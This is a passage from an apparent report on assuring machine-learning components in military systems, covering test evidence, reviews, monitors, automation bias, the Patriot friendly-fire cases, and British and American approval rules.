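Bloomfield and Rushby reply that extra steps often replace one large step with several smaller ones that are easier to justify, which should raise confidence in each. They consider the totals too pessimistic for judging a whole case, but useful for comparing its parts, deciding where more work would help, and guiding savings on less critical systems. This use is reasonable because reviewers can find the weakest branch of an argument from a rough figure even if its absolute value means little. It does not justify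 a rule such as "approve above 90%".

The conservative Bayesian method combines failure-free trials with an assessor's prior confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby's version needs prior confidence above 90%. They doubt that generic calculations will often reach that level, and expect assessors to make an overall human judgement instead.

### Checks on the evidence itself

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) recommends reviewers from outside the team that built the system, since insiders may have a conflict of interest, although outsiders have limited access to data and other information. Besides reading the maker's documents, these reviewers examine data, models and experimental results, and interview people ranging from managers and developers to users. Kim and colleagues tried the approach on a tool that labels business documents and one that allocates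 housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. The early results were encouraging, but they do not show that such reviews make systems better.

**Rerunning the results.** The reviewer asks for the model file, the recordings and the scoring program, and tries to reproduce the 564 finds. A different total might mean that the supplier sent another version, moved the alert threshold or corrected some answers by hand. Bloomfield and Rushby want the case to establish that the tested article is the real one, that the answer key comes from a trustworthy source, and that the testers followed a sound procedure. Rerunning helps check the article and the procedure, but it reproduces any mistakes in the answer key, so the reviewer also needs a new count.

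Two people who cannot see the detector's alerts might recount the vehicles on 30 of the 150 flights. The original staff listed 120 vehicles on those 30 flights. If the recount finds 12 more, all of which the detector missed, the full test probably contained about 60 vehicles that both the staff and the detector missed, and recall was about 85%. If it finds only one more, the same calculation gives 93%, and little of the challenge remains.

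**Testing on withheld data.** The reviewer can score the detector on flights that the developers have never seen. Suppose it finds 174 of 200 vehicles, or 87%, compared with 94% in the original test. If its true recall were the same on both sets and the vehicles were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance well under 1% of the time, so the first test was probably easier in some way. But the 95% interval for the new result runs from about 82% to 91%, so the claim of 90% could still be true. The reviewer should ask for more flights before rejecting the claim.

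Good results on withheld data do not resolve other doubts. If the reviewer's flights also contain only the army's own vehicles, good results on them do not weaken the challenge about enemy vehicles.

To check whether the test data overlaps with the training data, the reviewer needs a list of every training and test recording, with its date, place and vehicles. Software can search for near-duplicate images, but it may miss two very different images of the same tank on the same farm. The reviewer then removes the overlapping test data and scores the detector on the rest. Suppose 200 of the 600 test vehicles appeared on farms that were also in the training data, and the detector found 198 of them. It found 366 of the other 400, or 91.5%. That is above 90%, but with only 400 vehicles the margin is too small to support the 90% claim at 95% confidence.

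A reviewer should ask how long the red team worked, what access it had and what it tried, including the attempts that failed. If the team had only an afternoon and no access to the model file, its failure to find a successful attack is very weak evidence. When an attack succeeds, the reviewer can calculate how much it matters. Suppose a paint pattern cuts a detector's recall from 94% to 30%. Average recall drops below 90% once the enemy paints more than (94 − 90) ÷ (94 − 30) = 6.25% of its vehicles, or one in sixteen. If the paint is cheap, the maker has to find a defence or exclude painted vehicles from the claim, and the army may not want a detector with that exclusion.

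The maker should be able to produce a test plan, dated before the test, that states what result would have led it to withdraw the claim. If no result would have done so, passing the test doesn't support the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly advise teams to look for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false.

The exercise in which an ordinary unit found 36 of 40 vehicles partly meets this standard, because that result would be surprising if recall were 80% but not if it were 85%. The live flights over parked vehicles would be worse evidence of recall, because even a poor detector might find nearly every vehicle in the open.

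**Looking for what the report leaves out.** Bloomfield and Rushby retell a case from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft. Those that returned from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage but 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that the count covered only surviving aircraft. Aircraft with heavy engine damage had not come back, so the engines needed the armour.

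Drone tests can lose evidence in the same way, because a drone that crashes or loses its link may leave no recording. Suppose the range's records show 170 launches, but the report covers only 150 flights. At four vehicles per flight, the 20 missing flights leave out about 80 vehicles. If the detector found half of them, its overall recall drops from 94% to 89%. There may be good reasons to exclude some flights, such as fog, but whoever decides which to exclude should not know the detector's scores. Interviews are also useful, since an operator may remember a bad day that nobody recorded.

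Bloomfield and Rushby want evaluators to write a "sentencing statement" after the checks are complete. The statement sets out how the evaluators understand the system and its problems, their opinion of the case, and their decision about deployment. A later reader can then see whether the evaluators understood the evidence.

### Language models as reviewers

These checks take a lot of skilled work, so researchers have studied whether language models could do some of it. *CoDefeater* (2024) used two case studies to examine whether models could help analysts find defeaters, and *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) examined one model in the same role. Yu and colleagues asked models to review whole cases.

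Yu and colleagues had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) review four published cases written by people, including one for a pain-relief pump and one for part of a self-driving system. Each review applied one of the four steps in the Goal Structuring Notation standard. They tried three kinds of instructions: a basic request, a request with step-by-step guidance, and a request with that guidance and an example of a finished review. They ran every combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

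Two researchers agreed on guidelines for scoring the reviews, and one of them then scored all 960 for how informative, coherent and useful they were, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). With the basic request, the models' average scores ranged from 2.9 to 3.6. With guidance and an example, the averages improved to between 1.95 and 2.5, and DeepSeek-R1 did best.

The averages obscure a weakness in the most important step, trying to defeat the argument. With guidance and an example, usefulness scores for this step ranged from 3.0 to 3.55. Scores for finding structural errors ranged from 1.9 to 3.5, and three of the four models did clearly better at this than at defeating the argument. Even on structure, the models missed some duplicate labels and some unsupported claims. In the pump's case, two claims shared the label G3 and only one lacked evidence, but Gemini reported that both did.

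Yu and colleagues also had the models rate the quality of the cases. The average ratings looked similar, but a measure of agreement between models ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A team could get a different verdict by choosing a different model. If each model finds different real flaws, using several might help, but people would have to sort through more groundless objections.

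The study is a poor guide to what models can do now, because the four it tested date from 2024 or early 2025 and far more capable ones have since appeared. Some of the difficulties came from the set-up and would affect any reviewer. For example, the models did not have the documents the cases cited, so they objected to evidence they could not see. A reviewer who received only the argument for the detector, without the recordings or flight logs, could not have discovered the missing flights or the faulty count either.

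Yu and colleagues also had no agreed list of the flaws in each case, so they could not calculate what share of them the models found. They did not compare the models with human reviewers, who also miss flaws. Researchers could learn more by planting known flaws in a case, such as a leaked test set or a discarded flight, and giving people and current models the same documents. They could then count how many flaws each group found and how many of its objections were groundless.

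## Residual risk, safeguards and the human operator

A review can leave doubts that nobody can remove before fielding. The maker of the invented detector may have no captured enemy vehicles to test it on, and no test can show what camouflage the enemy will use next spring. If the army fields the detector anyway, it takes on a residual risk, the risk that remains after all mitigations. In Britain and the United States, an official has to accept that risk.

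Before anyone can accept a doubt as a risk, engineers have to describe the harm it could lead to. For example, if nobody has tested the detector on buses, the hazard created by that gap in knowledge is that the detector reports a bus as a troop carrier, an artillery battery fires on it, and passengers die. An official can ask how likely that is, how bad it would be and what would prevent it. Doubts about missed vehicles often lead to a risk to the mission, such as a failed attack. Safety rules mainly cover harm to people, equipment and the environment, so a commander has to weigh mission risk separately.

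### The American hazard matrix

MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, grades each hazard by severity and probability. A catastrophic mishap can cause death or permanent total disability. A critical one can cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. A marginal one can cause an injury that keeps someone off work for at least a day, and a negligible one can cause a lesser injury. The severity grades also cover damage to equipment and the environment. An appendix gives example probability ranges.

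| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

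DoD's engineering instruction (2020) sets out who must accept each class of risk before the system exposes anyone to a known hazard. The programme manager accepts low and medium risks, a program executive officer accepts serious ones, and the service's top acquisition official accepts high ones. A user representative must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

The middle level is changing. In November 2025 the department announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace program executive officers (Lopez, 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*). The Air Force made the change in July 2026. Its process guide treats the two titles as synonymous until it rewrites its policies (AFACPO, 2026, *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)*). Serious risks therefore presumably go to the new executives.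 The users' agreement is an important check because these executives are also responsible for delivering equipment quickly.

A probability in the matrix means little without a period of exposure. Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), a safety rule for an Air Force test centre, requires analysts to state the period in hours, events or years of service. Suppose the detector has a one in 10,000 chance per flight of causing a death. For a single flight, that probability counts as remote and the risk as serious. Over 1,000 flights, the chance of at least one death is about 9.5%, which counts as probable and makes the risk high. With the same evidence, an analyst who chose the shorter period could send the decision to a more junior official.

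### The British test

British law instead requires a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, traces this test to a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. Whoever is responsible for a risk may leave out a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

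This differs from an ordinary cost-benefit comparison because a measure can cost more than it is worth and still be compulsory. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. HSE offers no formula for the cases in between, though it accepts a larger disproportion when the risk is large.

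A risk must also be tolerable. The MOD's *Defence Acquisition Safety Policy (JSP 376)* (2024) says this depends on whether wider society, not just the people directly exposed, would accept the risk. A project may have taken every practicable measure to reduce a risk and still be left with one that society would refuse. *Safety Risk Management* (2026), the DSA's guidance on munitions, applies the same two tests to explosives.

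British organisations also use matrices, but a risk's position in the matrix does not show that it is ALARP or tolerable, as the MAA's *Ownership and Management of Operating Risk (Risk to Life)* makes clear for military aviation. A low risk may not be ALARP if a cheap measure would remove it. In the American matrix, the class mostly determines who decides whether to accept the risk, though the standard also tells engineers to eliminate hazards where they can.

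### When the failure rate is uncertain

Both approaches need an estimate of how often the system will fail, and for a learned component that estimate is often very uncertain. If the detector makes 300 independent test flights without a dangerous error, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% per flight. The true rate could still be occasional, remote or improbable, as the matrix defines those terms. If such an error could kill someone, the risk could be high, serious or medium, and any of three officials could be the right one to accept it. Showing that the error is improbable would take about three million flights without a dangerous error.

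A cautious programme could classify the risk by the upper end of the range. That would prevent a junior official from accepting a risk that later proves to be high, but it would also send many minor risks to busy senior officials, who might sign without reading. The upper end is also valid only for the tested conditions.

MIL-STD-882E states that the probability of a software failure is difficult to determine, and it grades software by how much control it has over a hazard. It requires the most rigorous analysis and testing for software that can cause harm before anyone can intervene, and less for software that only informs a person. This avoids inventing a failure rate, but much of the extra rigour consists of checking requirements, design and code, which works less well for a model whose coefficients have no plain meaning.

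A 2023 presentation published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, said that the standard had no guidance on machine learning and was under revision. By 2024 a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard as a whole and was considering a new edition, according to a later NDIA presentation. In May 2026 the Arnold test centre was still using the existing edition with amendments called Change 1.

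The British test has a similar difficulty. Suppose the army uses the detector in live-fire training, and a second camera costing £30,000 a year would halve the chance of a fatal accident. Assessors value preventing a death at £2 million. If the chance of a death is one in 1,000 per year, the camera's benefit is worth £1,000 a year, and the camera costs 30 times that. If the chance is one in 50, the benefit is worth £20,000 a year, and the camera costs only 1.5 times that. An assessor could reasonably reject the camera in the first case but would probably have to require it in the second, and test evidence might be consistent with both probabilities.

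Usually, assessors can avoid this calculation by comparing a system's safety measures with established good practice. A new technology may have no established good practice of its own, in which case HSE expects people to follow existing good practice as far as it applies, then ask what more they could do. For the detector, the army could use its normal rules for checking a target before firing, then consider extra measures for errors specific to machine learning.

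### Limits on use

The simplest safeguard is to use the detector only where it works. The claim already excludes fog, so the army can order units not to rely on the detector in fog. But the order helps only if an operator notices the fog in time. In the fog experiment described earlier, performance fell fastest in the lightest fog, which an operator may barely see on a screen.

In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) suggest warning the operator near the edge of the operating domain, or testing the system somewhat beyond its expected conditions of use. They caution that the edge may be hard to detect, so testers need to fly the system on both sides of it and record whether the warning comes before performance drops. Testers also need evidence that units obey the limits of the operating domain. A brigade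 under attack may use a drone in fog because it has nothing else, and an assurance case that assumes units always obey will underestimate the risk.

### Monitors and fallback modes

A run-time monitor is a separate program that checks a learned component's output during use and blocks anything that breaks a fixed rule. For the drone, it might reject an alert about a vehicle that is outside an approved area or appears to be moving at 200 kilometres per hour. Engineers write these rules by hand, so they can trace each one to a requirement and test it at its limits. They cannot write a rule that separates every bus from every troop carrier, which is why they needed a learned component. The monitor can therefore limit where an error does harm, but it does not catch many of the recognition errors.

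To test a monitor, engineers feed it bad outputs and count how many it blocks. They also count how many good alerts it rejects, because a unit may switch off a monitor that often gets in the way. They also need to check whether the monitor depends on the same information as the component it is checking. Suppose one alert in 1,000 has a dangerously wrong position, and the monitor misses one in 100 of these. One alert in 100,000 would then be wrong and still get through. But if half the wrong positions come from jammed satellite navigation, and the monitor relies on the same signal, it will miss all of those, and about one alert in 2,000 will be wrong and still get through.

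A system enters a fallback mode when it can no longer work normally. A drone, for example, might stop sending alerts and show its operator plain video, or fly home. Testers have to trigger the fallback in realistic conditions, because a response that is safe for one machine may be dangerous for several. The Navy found this when a dozen drone boats idled together. SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026), from an American systems engineering research centre, treats fallbacks, alerts and the ability to disable a model as parts of the design that engineers should be able to trace and audit. A record of every activation would let reviewers check whether the fallback started when it should have.

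If the fallback is for a person to take over the task, that person must still be able to do it. A soldier who has relied on the detector for six months may have become slower at searching video without it, so testers should measure unaided performance after long use as well as straight after training.

### How much an operator adds

Many assurance cases for learned components rely on a human who approves or overrides the output. The value of this safeguard depends on how often the human corrects the component's own errors:

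remaining miss rate = detector's miss rate × (1 − share of its misses that the operator catches)

Suppose the detector misses 5% of targets. If the operator independently catches 80% of those misses, 1% of targets remain undetected. But the detector and the operator may fail on the same hard images, such as a tank in shadow under a net. If the operator therefore catches only 40% of the misses, 3% of targets remain undetected. If the operator uses the detector for cueing and looks only at the places it flags, the full 5% remain undetected.

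Testing the operator alone would not show whether the operator tends to miss the same vehicles as the detector. An operator who finds 82% of the vehicles that the detector finds, but only 40% of those it misses, still finds about 80% overall. A report that gives only the overall figure would make the operator look like an independent check. Testers need to score the operator on the images that the detector got wrong.

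Images of vehicles that the system missed are scarce. At a 5% miss rate, testers need about 2,000 vehicles to collect 100 misses. If they have only ten misses and the operator catches eight, the 95% interval for the catch rate is 44% to 97%. The remaining miss rate could then be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.8%, before allowing for differences between operators. Testers can save time by collecting misses from stored recordings and showing them to many operators, though this leaves out the distractions of a real patrol.

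Safety engineers are wary of relying on people even for simpler tasks. The Arnold test centre's rule puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work between 0.001 and 0.1. If a major safeguard depends on human action, analysts cannot rate the probability of a mishap below "occasional". They also cannot count training, signs and protective equipment alone as a major safeguard. The rule covers hazards at test facilities, not weapons in combat, where tired people have to make harder judgements. The 20% and 60% failure rates in the detector example are well above the rule's range because finding a hidden tank is much harder than following a checklist.

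The British ministry ranks safety measures in this order of preference: removing a hazard, replacing it, isolating people from it by engineering, changing how people work, and providing protective equipment. A rule that an analyst must approve every alert is a change to how people work, which ranks fourth, so a maker relying on one should explain why a better design could not reduce the risk further.

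### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-documented military case of people failing to supervise automation involves the Patriot air-defence system. Patriot used conventional software, so the case is evidence about operators and organisations rather than neural networks. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the system misidentified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. American units shot down both aircraft, killing three crew members.

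Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the campaign, nine successful ones against ballistic missiles and two against the friendly aircraft. Hawley, an Army psychologist, took part in a study of the human causes after the official investigations. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. That judgement is compatible with Hawley's count, because a system can hit nearly all its intended targets and also hit friendly aircraft.

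The problem was worse because enemy missiles were much rarer than friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged enemy missiles only nine times. Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft in only about one of every 20,000 sorties, but these shootdowns made up 18% of its engagements. The Board estimated that Patriot units may have had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely error could be expected to occur.

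Several safeguards failed together. Patriot was supposed to recognise friendly aircraft by sending them a coded radio signal and waiting for a reply. The Board found that this system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries were also poorly connected to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters, so crews had little independent information to check the computer's output against.

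The crews were badly prepared to question the system. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and Hawley describes a culture of "trusting the system without question" and training that consisted of rote drills. The Army also tended to give key crew positions to inexperienced soldiers. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

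A series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify what it was tracking, but developers did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not cover it. This was a failure of risk acceptance as well as of supervision, because the Army kept using a system with a known fault, and the people meant to catch its errors did not know what errors to expect.

Hawley warns against blaming the operators too heavily, since they largely did what the Army had trained them to do. He explains how the organisation reached that point but does not reconstruct each decision, and the full investigations are classified. The Board also found that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. The public record is not enough to determine whether a better-trained crew would have saved either aircraft.

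The Board recommended more human control, a working identification system and safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also acknowledged that Patriot was so automatic because crews facing a heavy missile attack would have little time to think. In a later account published by CNAS (2017), Hawley explains that Patriot has both an automatic and a semi-automatic mode. A crew could use the slower, semi-automatic mode when many friendly aircraft are flying, but it would have to know when to switch. Requiring approval for every shot might prevent another friendly-fire incident, but could also let an enemy missile through.

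### Measuring automation bias

Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on a machine. An operator with this bias may stop watching for errors or accept the machine's answer despite evidence against it. The operator can therefore be a much weaker safeguard than their performance without the machine would suggest.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a study of automation bias among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, a tendency that levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and whether the adviser was described as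 highly competent.

The participants were members of the public and nobody could die if they were wrong, so their error rates do not apply to trained crews. The pattern is still a reason to test whether training helps instead of assuming that it does. A half-day introduction to the detector might move soldiers from distrust to excessive trust, especially if the instructor mainly shows them its successes.

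Recent British work on human oversight offers more argument than measurement. LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), a post from a British AI security programme, argues that human oversight cannot detect every unusual failure or always keep up with faster systems, but it presents no data on operators. To find failures in advance, Larwood and colleagues map each point at which a person and a machine exchange information, then ask how the exchange could go wrong. In their invented air traffic example, an AI system recommends a landing sequence that a controller cannot understand in time. The controller might follow it blindly or learn to ignore the system. The method can help testers decide what to examine, but it does not estimate how often either response would occur.

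An army can measure this for its own operators by comparing their judgements with and without the machine. Suppose it tests them on 100 stored images, all of which the detector gets wrong. Operators who cannot see the detector's answers judge 80 correctly, while similar operators who can see them judge 55 correctly. The detector's advice has led operators to misjudge 25 more images. An assurance case should use the 55% figure, because operators will see the detector's answers in service.

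Even that figure may be too high. When half the images in a test contain an error, operators soon learn to expect one, but in service they may go hours without seeing any. A more realistic test would plant errors about as often as they occur in use. If one alert in 50 is false and an operator handles 100 alerts per shift, the operator sees only two false alerts per shift. Collecting 50 would take 25 shifts, so good evidence about the human safeguard may take longer to gather than good evidence about the detector.

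Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in what operators accept once the detector is in service. Suppose spot checks show that 17 of every 100 alerts are false, but an analyst approves 98 of every 100. At least 15 of those approved alerts are false. An analyst who approves only 40 has rejected at least 43 correct alerts, and the unit is losing most of the benefit of the detector.

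## How British and American authorities decide

An official has to decide whether the evidence from tests, assurance cases and reviews is good enough. Under British policy, the people responsible for the risk judge the evidence, and higher risks need approval at a more senior level. Aircraft also have to satisfy a regulator. American law requires an independent director to judge the tests of major weapons, but someone else decides whether to field them.

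### The British aviation regulator's notice

The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) is a five-page notice about AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. The guidance creates no new rules, but applicants can learn from it what evidence the regulator will look for. It would apply to software that steers an attack drone onto a target, but mostly not to the invented detector, because the detector only sends alerts.

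The authority wants developers to define performance targets for the operating context and to show that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. It gives no figures for the targets or the confidence level, so each applicant has to propose and defend its own. Demonstrating the same target with 99% confidence takes more than six times as many failure-free flights as with 50%.

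When a learned component replaces other software or a person, developers have to consider whether the old performance target is still acceptable. If it is, they may be able to argue that the new component is "globally at least equivalent" to what it replaces. They then don't have to invent a target, but they do need good evidence about the old method as well. Suppose human observers and a detector each find 85% of 200 vehicles, on separate flights. At 95% confidence, the detector could be almost six percentage points worse. Reducing that margin to two points would take about 1,700 vehicles for each.

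A new component can also match the old one overall and still be much worse in some conditions. If observers find 80% of vehicles everywhere, while the detector finds 95% in the open and 30% under nets, the detector finds more vehicles overall when one in ten is under a net. It finds fewer once that share passes 23%. An argument from equivalence therefore holds only for a stated mix of conditions.

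For early uses, the authority recommends training the model with a suitable method, such as supervised learning on a large, high-quality dataset, and then freezing it. Freezing keeps the model the same as the one tested. If it kept adjusting itself in flight, the test evidence might no longer apply by the next sortie. The authority expects "significant certification challenges" for any adaptive system with a safety function. On a drone, such a system would probably have an assurance deficit, a gap in knowledge that limits confidence in the safety case, and might need manual overrides or a kill switch.

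The Military Aviation Authority says that testing an AI component in all foreseeable operating conditions is not feasible, and that such testing "is no substitute for appropriate development assurance". Development assurance is evidence about how engineers built a system, such as traceable requirements, design reviews and records of how they chose the training data. The authority takes the same view of other complex software.

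Learned components make this demand hard to meet because engineers cannot trace the components' requirements in the usual way. The authority acknowledges that the resulting risks may be difficult to quantify and that it cannot yet prescribe a general solution. It advises depending less on the learned component. Engineers can do this by surrounding it with run-time monitors that limit what the whole aircraft does. These monitors suit flight controllers better than recognition software because a flight controller's dangerous outputs, such as a dive below a minimum height, are fairly easy to define.

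The authority expects applicants for certified aircraft to agree their approach with it through a formal review item. How much scrutiny an uncertified drone receives depends on the danger to other people, the drone's technical characteristics and its intended use. Where no suitable AI standard exists, developers must still gather evidence from trials, testing and analysis, and they need a way to look for evidence that the system is unsafe once it is flying.

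### Who approves under JSP 936

JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, covers everything from personnel software to weapons. Staff rate each use of AI for ethical risk by combining the likelihood and the impact of harm, and the rating determines who must approve it. Ethical risk includes unreliability, because reliability is one of the ministry's five ethical principles.

| Risk rating | Who approves |
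|---|---|
| Critical or severe | the Second Permanent Under Secretary, a top civil servant in the ministry, or ministers by exception |
| Major | a body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | the organisation responsible, which may delegate the decision |

The rating depends on residual risk, which the ministry defines as the severity that remains if the mitigations are "in place and working as intended". Under that definition, a decision can be made at too junior a level. Suppose an attack drone's main safeguard is an operator who approves each target. The risk might be rated moderate on the assumption that the operator catches most of the drone's mistakes. If automation bias leads the operator to accept most of them, the risk might be severe, and the approval should have gone to the Second Permanent Under Secretary. Project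 teams must make their first assessment at the outset, when they are unlikely to have tested the operator. They must repeat it when material changes alter the risk, so a poor result in operator trials should prompt a new rating.

The ministry's AI policy unit gives special attention to weapons and to novel or contentious uses of AI. For any component with a risk rated major or above, staff should record why they chose AI over existing technology and get agreement to that choice. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, its owners must withdraw it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

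Outside aviation, the risk owner decides whether the evidence is adequate and may work for the organisation that wants the system, so the judgement is not very independent. Each organisation's executive board must send the Second Permanent Under Secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The ministry recommends, but does not require, an independent check on large projects and those with significant ethical risk. An outside regulator examines flight controllers, but may not examine software that proposes battle plans.

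### The evidence the ministry asks for

In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks recommended practice. The difference matters for several of the rules on test evidence.

| Subject | What the project has to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | set targets for the operating context and demonstrate them with confidence that matches the risk | must |
| Operating domain | test across the whole domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases | must |
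| Unexpected inputs | demonstrate safe behaviour outside the domain | must |
| Data | keep training, test and verification data separate | must |
| Source of verification data | collect it separately from the training data where possible | should |
| Test system | analyse and mitigate any differences from the operational system | must |
| Sufficiency | support the argument that the testing was enough, for instance with measures of coverage | should |

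A project must therefore test widely, but it is only advised to provide evidence that it tested widely enough. The requirement that confidence match the risk fills part of this gap. But the ministry deliberately gives no scale of dependability, so two risk owners could look at the same 40 vehicles in an exercise and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking a rule.

The ministry accepts that it may be impossible to explain how a learned model reached a particular answer, and relies on testing to understand the overall risk. Tests therefore have a more prominent role than in the aviation notice. The two documents are compatible because JSP 936 also calls for evidence about design, data and requirements, but a drone maker cannot satisfy the aviation regulator with a good test score alone.

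Staff who buy a civilian product for military use must also identify how the conditions it was designed for differ from their own, and test how far its performance drops. The Ministry of Defence calls this difference the "military delta". A commercial drone, for example, may be designed for clear skies and a working radio link. The ministry demands the same confidence in a purchased system as in one it develops itself. If a supplier cannot provide the evidence, the ministry's own teams may have to produce it.

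### Difficulties in applying JSP 936

When the ministry published JSP 936 in November 2024, it said the policy was in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. A project team that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it, provided that staff assess and manage the additional risk. Some flexibility is unavoidable when nobody knows how to satisfy a requirement for a particular kind of AI. But a team that has run out of time could make a similar request, so the approver needs to know the reason for it.

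Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examined these problems in *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026). They identified eight areas of difficulty, including, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, the handling of evidence, human-AI interaction and ethics. They also asked what makes evidence and argument adequate, the judgement that JSP 936 leaves to risk owners. They concluded that the policy is a sound basis for governance but that the ministry needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations to apply it. Because the study is a structured reading of the policy's requirements, it is good evidence of where projects are likely to struggle but does not show how many projects have struggled.

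The Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for practitioners (2026). According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it covers a system's life cycle and indicates how the ministry expects suppliers to provide evidence. Outside help may be harder to find. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, report limits on both the supply of AI assurance services and the demand for them. The two shortages could reinforce each other, since few firms will train assessors if customers rarely ask for assessments.

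### The American test director's two judgements

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. In an August 2026 letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), members of Congress recall the scandals that led to it, including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. The director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, so the officials who run a weapons programme cannot change the director's findings.

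Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the first limited batches, until it has completed initial operational testing. The director then gives an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. A weapon is effective if typical troops can accomplish their mission with it in realistic conditions, and suitable if it is reliable, safe and easy enough to maintain that they can keep using it.

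The director judges adequacy separately because a weapon can do well in a poor test. Suppose an attack drone hits 15 of 17 targets on a range with no jamming. The director could find the test inadequate, because the 15 hits would be weak evidence of how the drone would perform against an enemy that jams constantly. The early HX-2 drones' reported trouble with jamming in Ukraine would have counted against effectiveness. Their failed launches would have counted against suitability, even if every drone that flew had hit its target.

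The law requires the director's report before the decision on full production, but does not require it to be favourable. The official with authority over the programme, often the service's own top acquisition official, can approve production of a weapon that the director has judged ineffective. If the department wants to use a major weapon before that decision, the director must report on what testing has shown so far, but cannot prevent its use. The director's influence comes largely from informing Congress, which controls the funding and can ask the official for an explanation.

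This arrangement keeps the decision from influencing the judgement. Directors who could veto a mediocre drone that commanders badly needed would face pressure to call it effective. Because they only report, they can state plainly what the drone fails to do, while someone else is responsible for the decision and its consequences.

The legal duty to report applies to major programmes, the most expensive ones. The director can oversee others, but may never give a verdict on a small piece of software that a service buys cheaply or adds to existing equipment. The invented detector would probably depend on the service's own test agency.

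### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The Pentagon requires an additional review for some autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, such a weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Both reviews include the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in the first review and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in the second.

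Under the 2023 directive, testing has to show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon also has to keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. Its design must let the people who command and operate it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University argues that people can exercise this judgement only if they understand the system's operating boundaries, which takes rigorous testing and training. A commander who doesn't know that a drone confuses buses with troop carriers cannot properly judge where to send it.

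The exemptions cover many weapons with learned components. A drone that follows a target chosen by its operator is semi-autonomous and does not need the review. The same drone needs the review if it searches an area and chooses a target itself. The two versions might have the same airframe, camera and warhead, and a software update could turn one into the other. Supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks are also exempt. The invented detector is exempt too, since it attacks nothing, even though artillery might fire on its alerts.

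The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review of the weapon, in cases of urgent military need. The three officials are also part of the department that wants the weapon. They are more senior than a programme manager and have a wider view, but they are not independent testers and rely on evidence that others collect.

### Cuts to the test office

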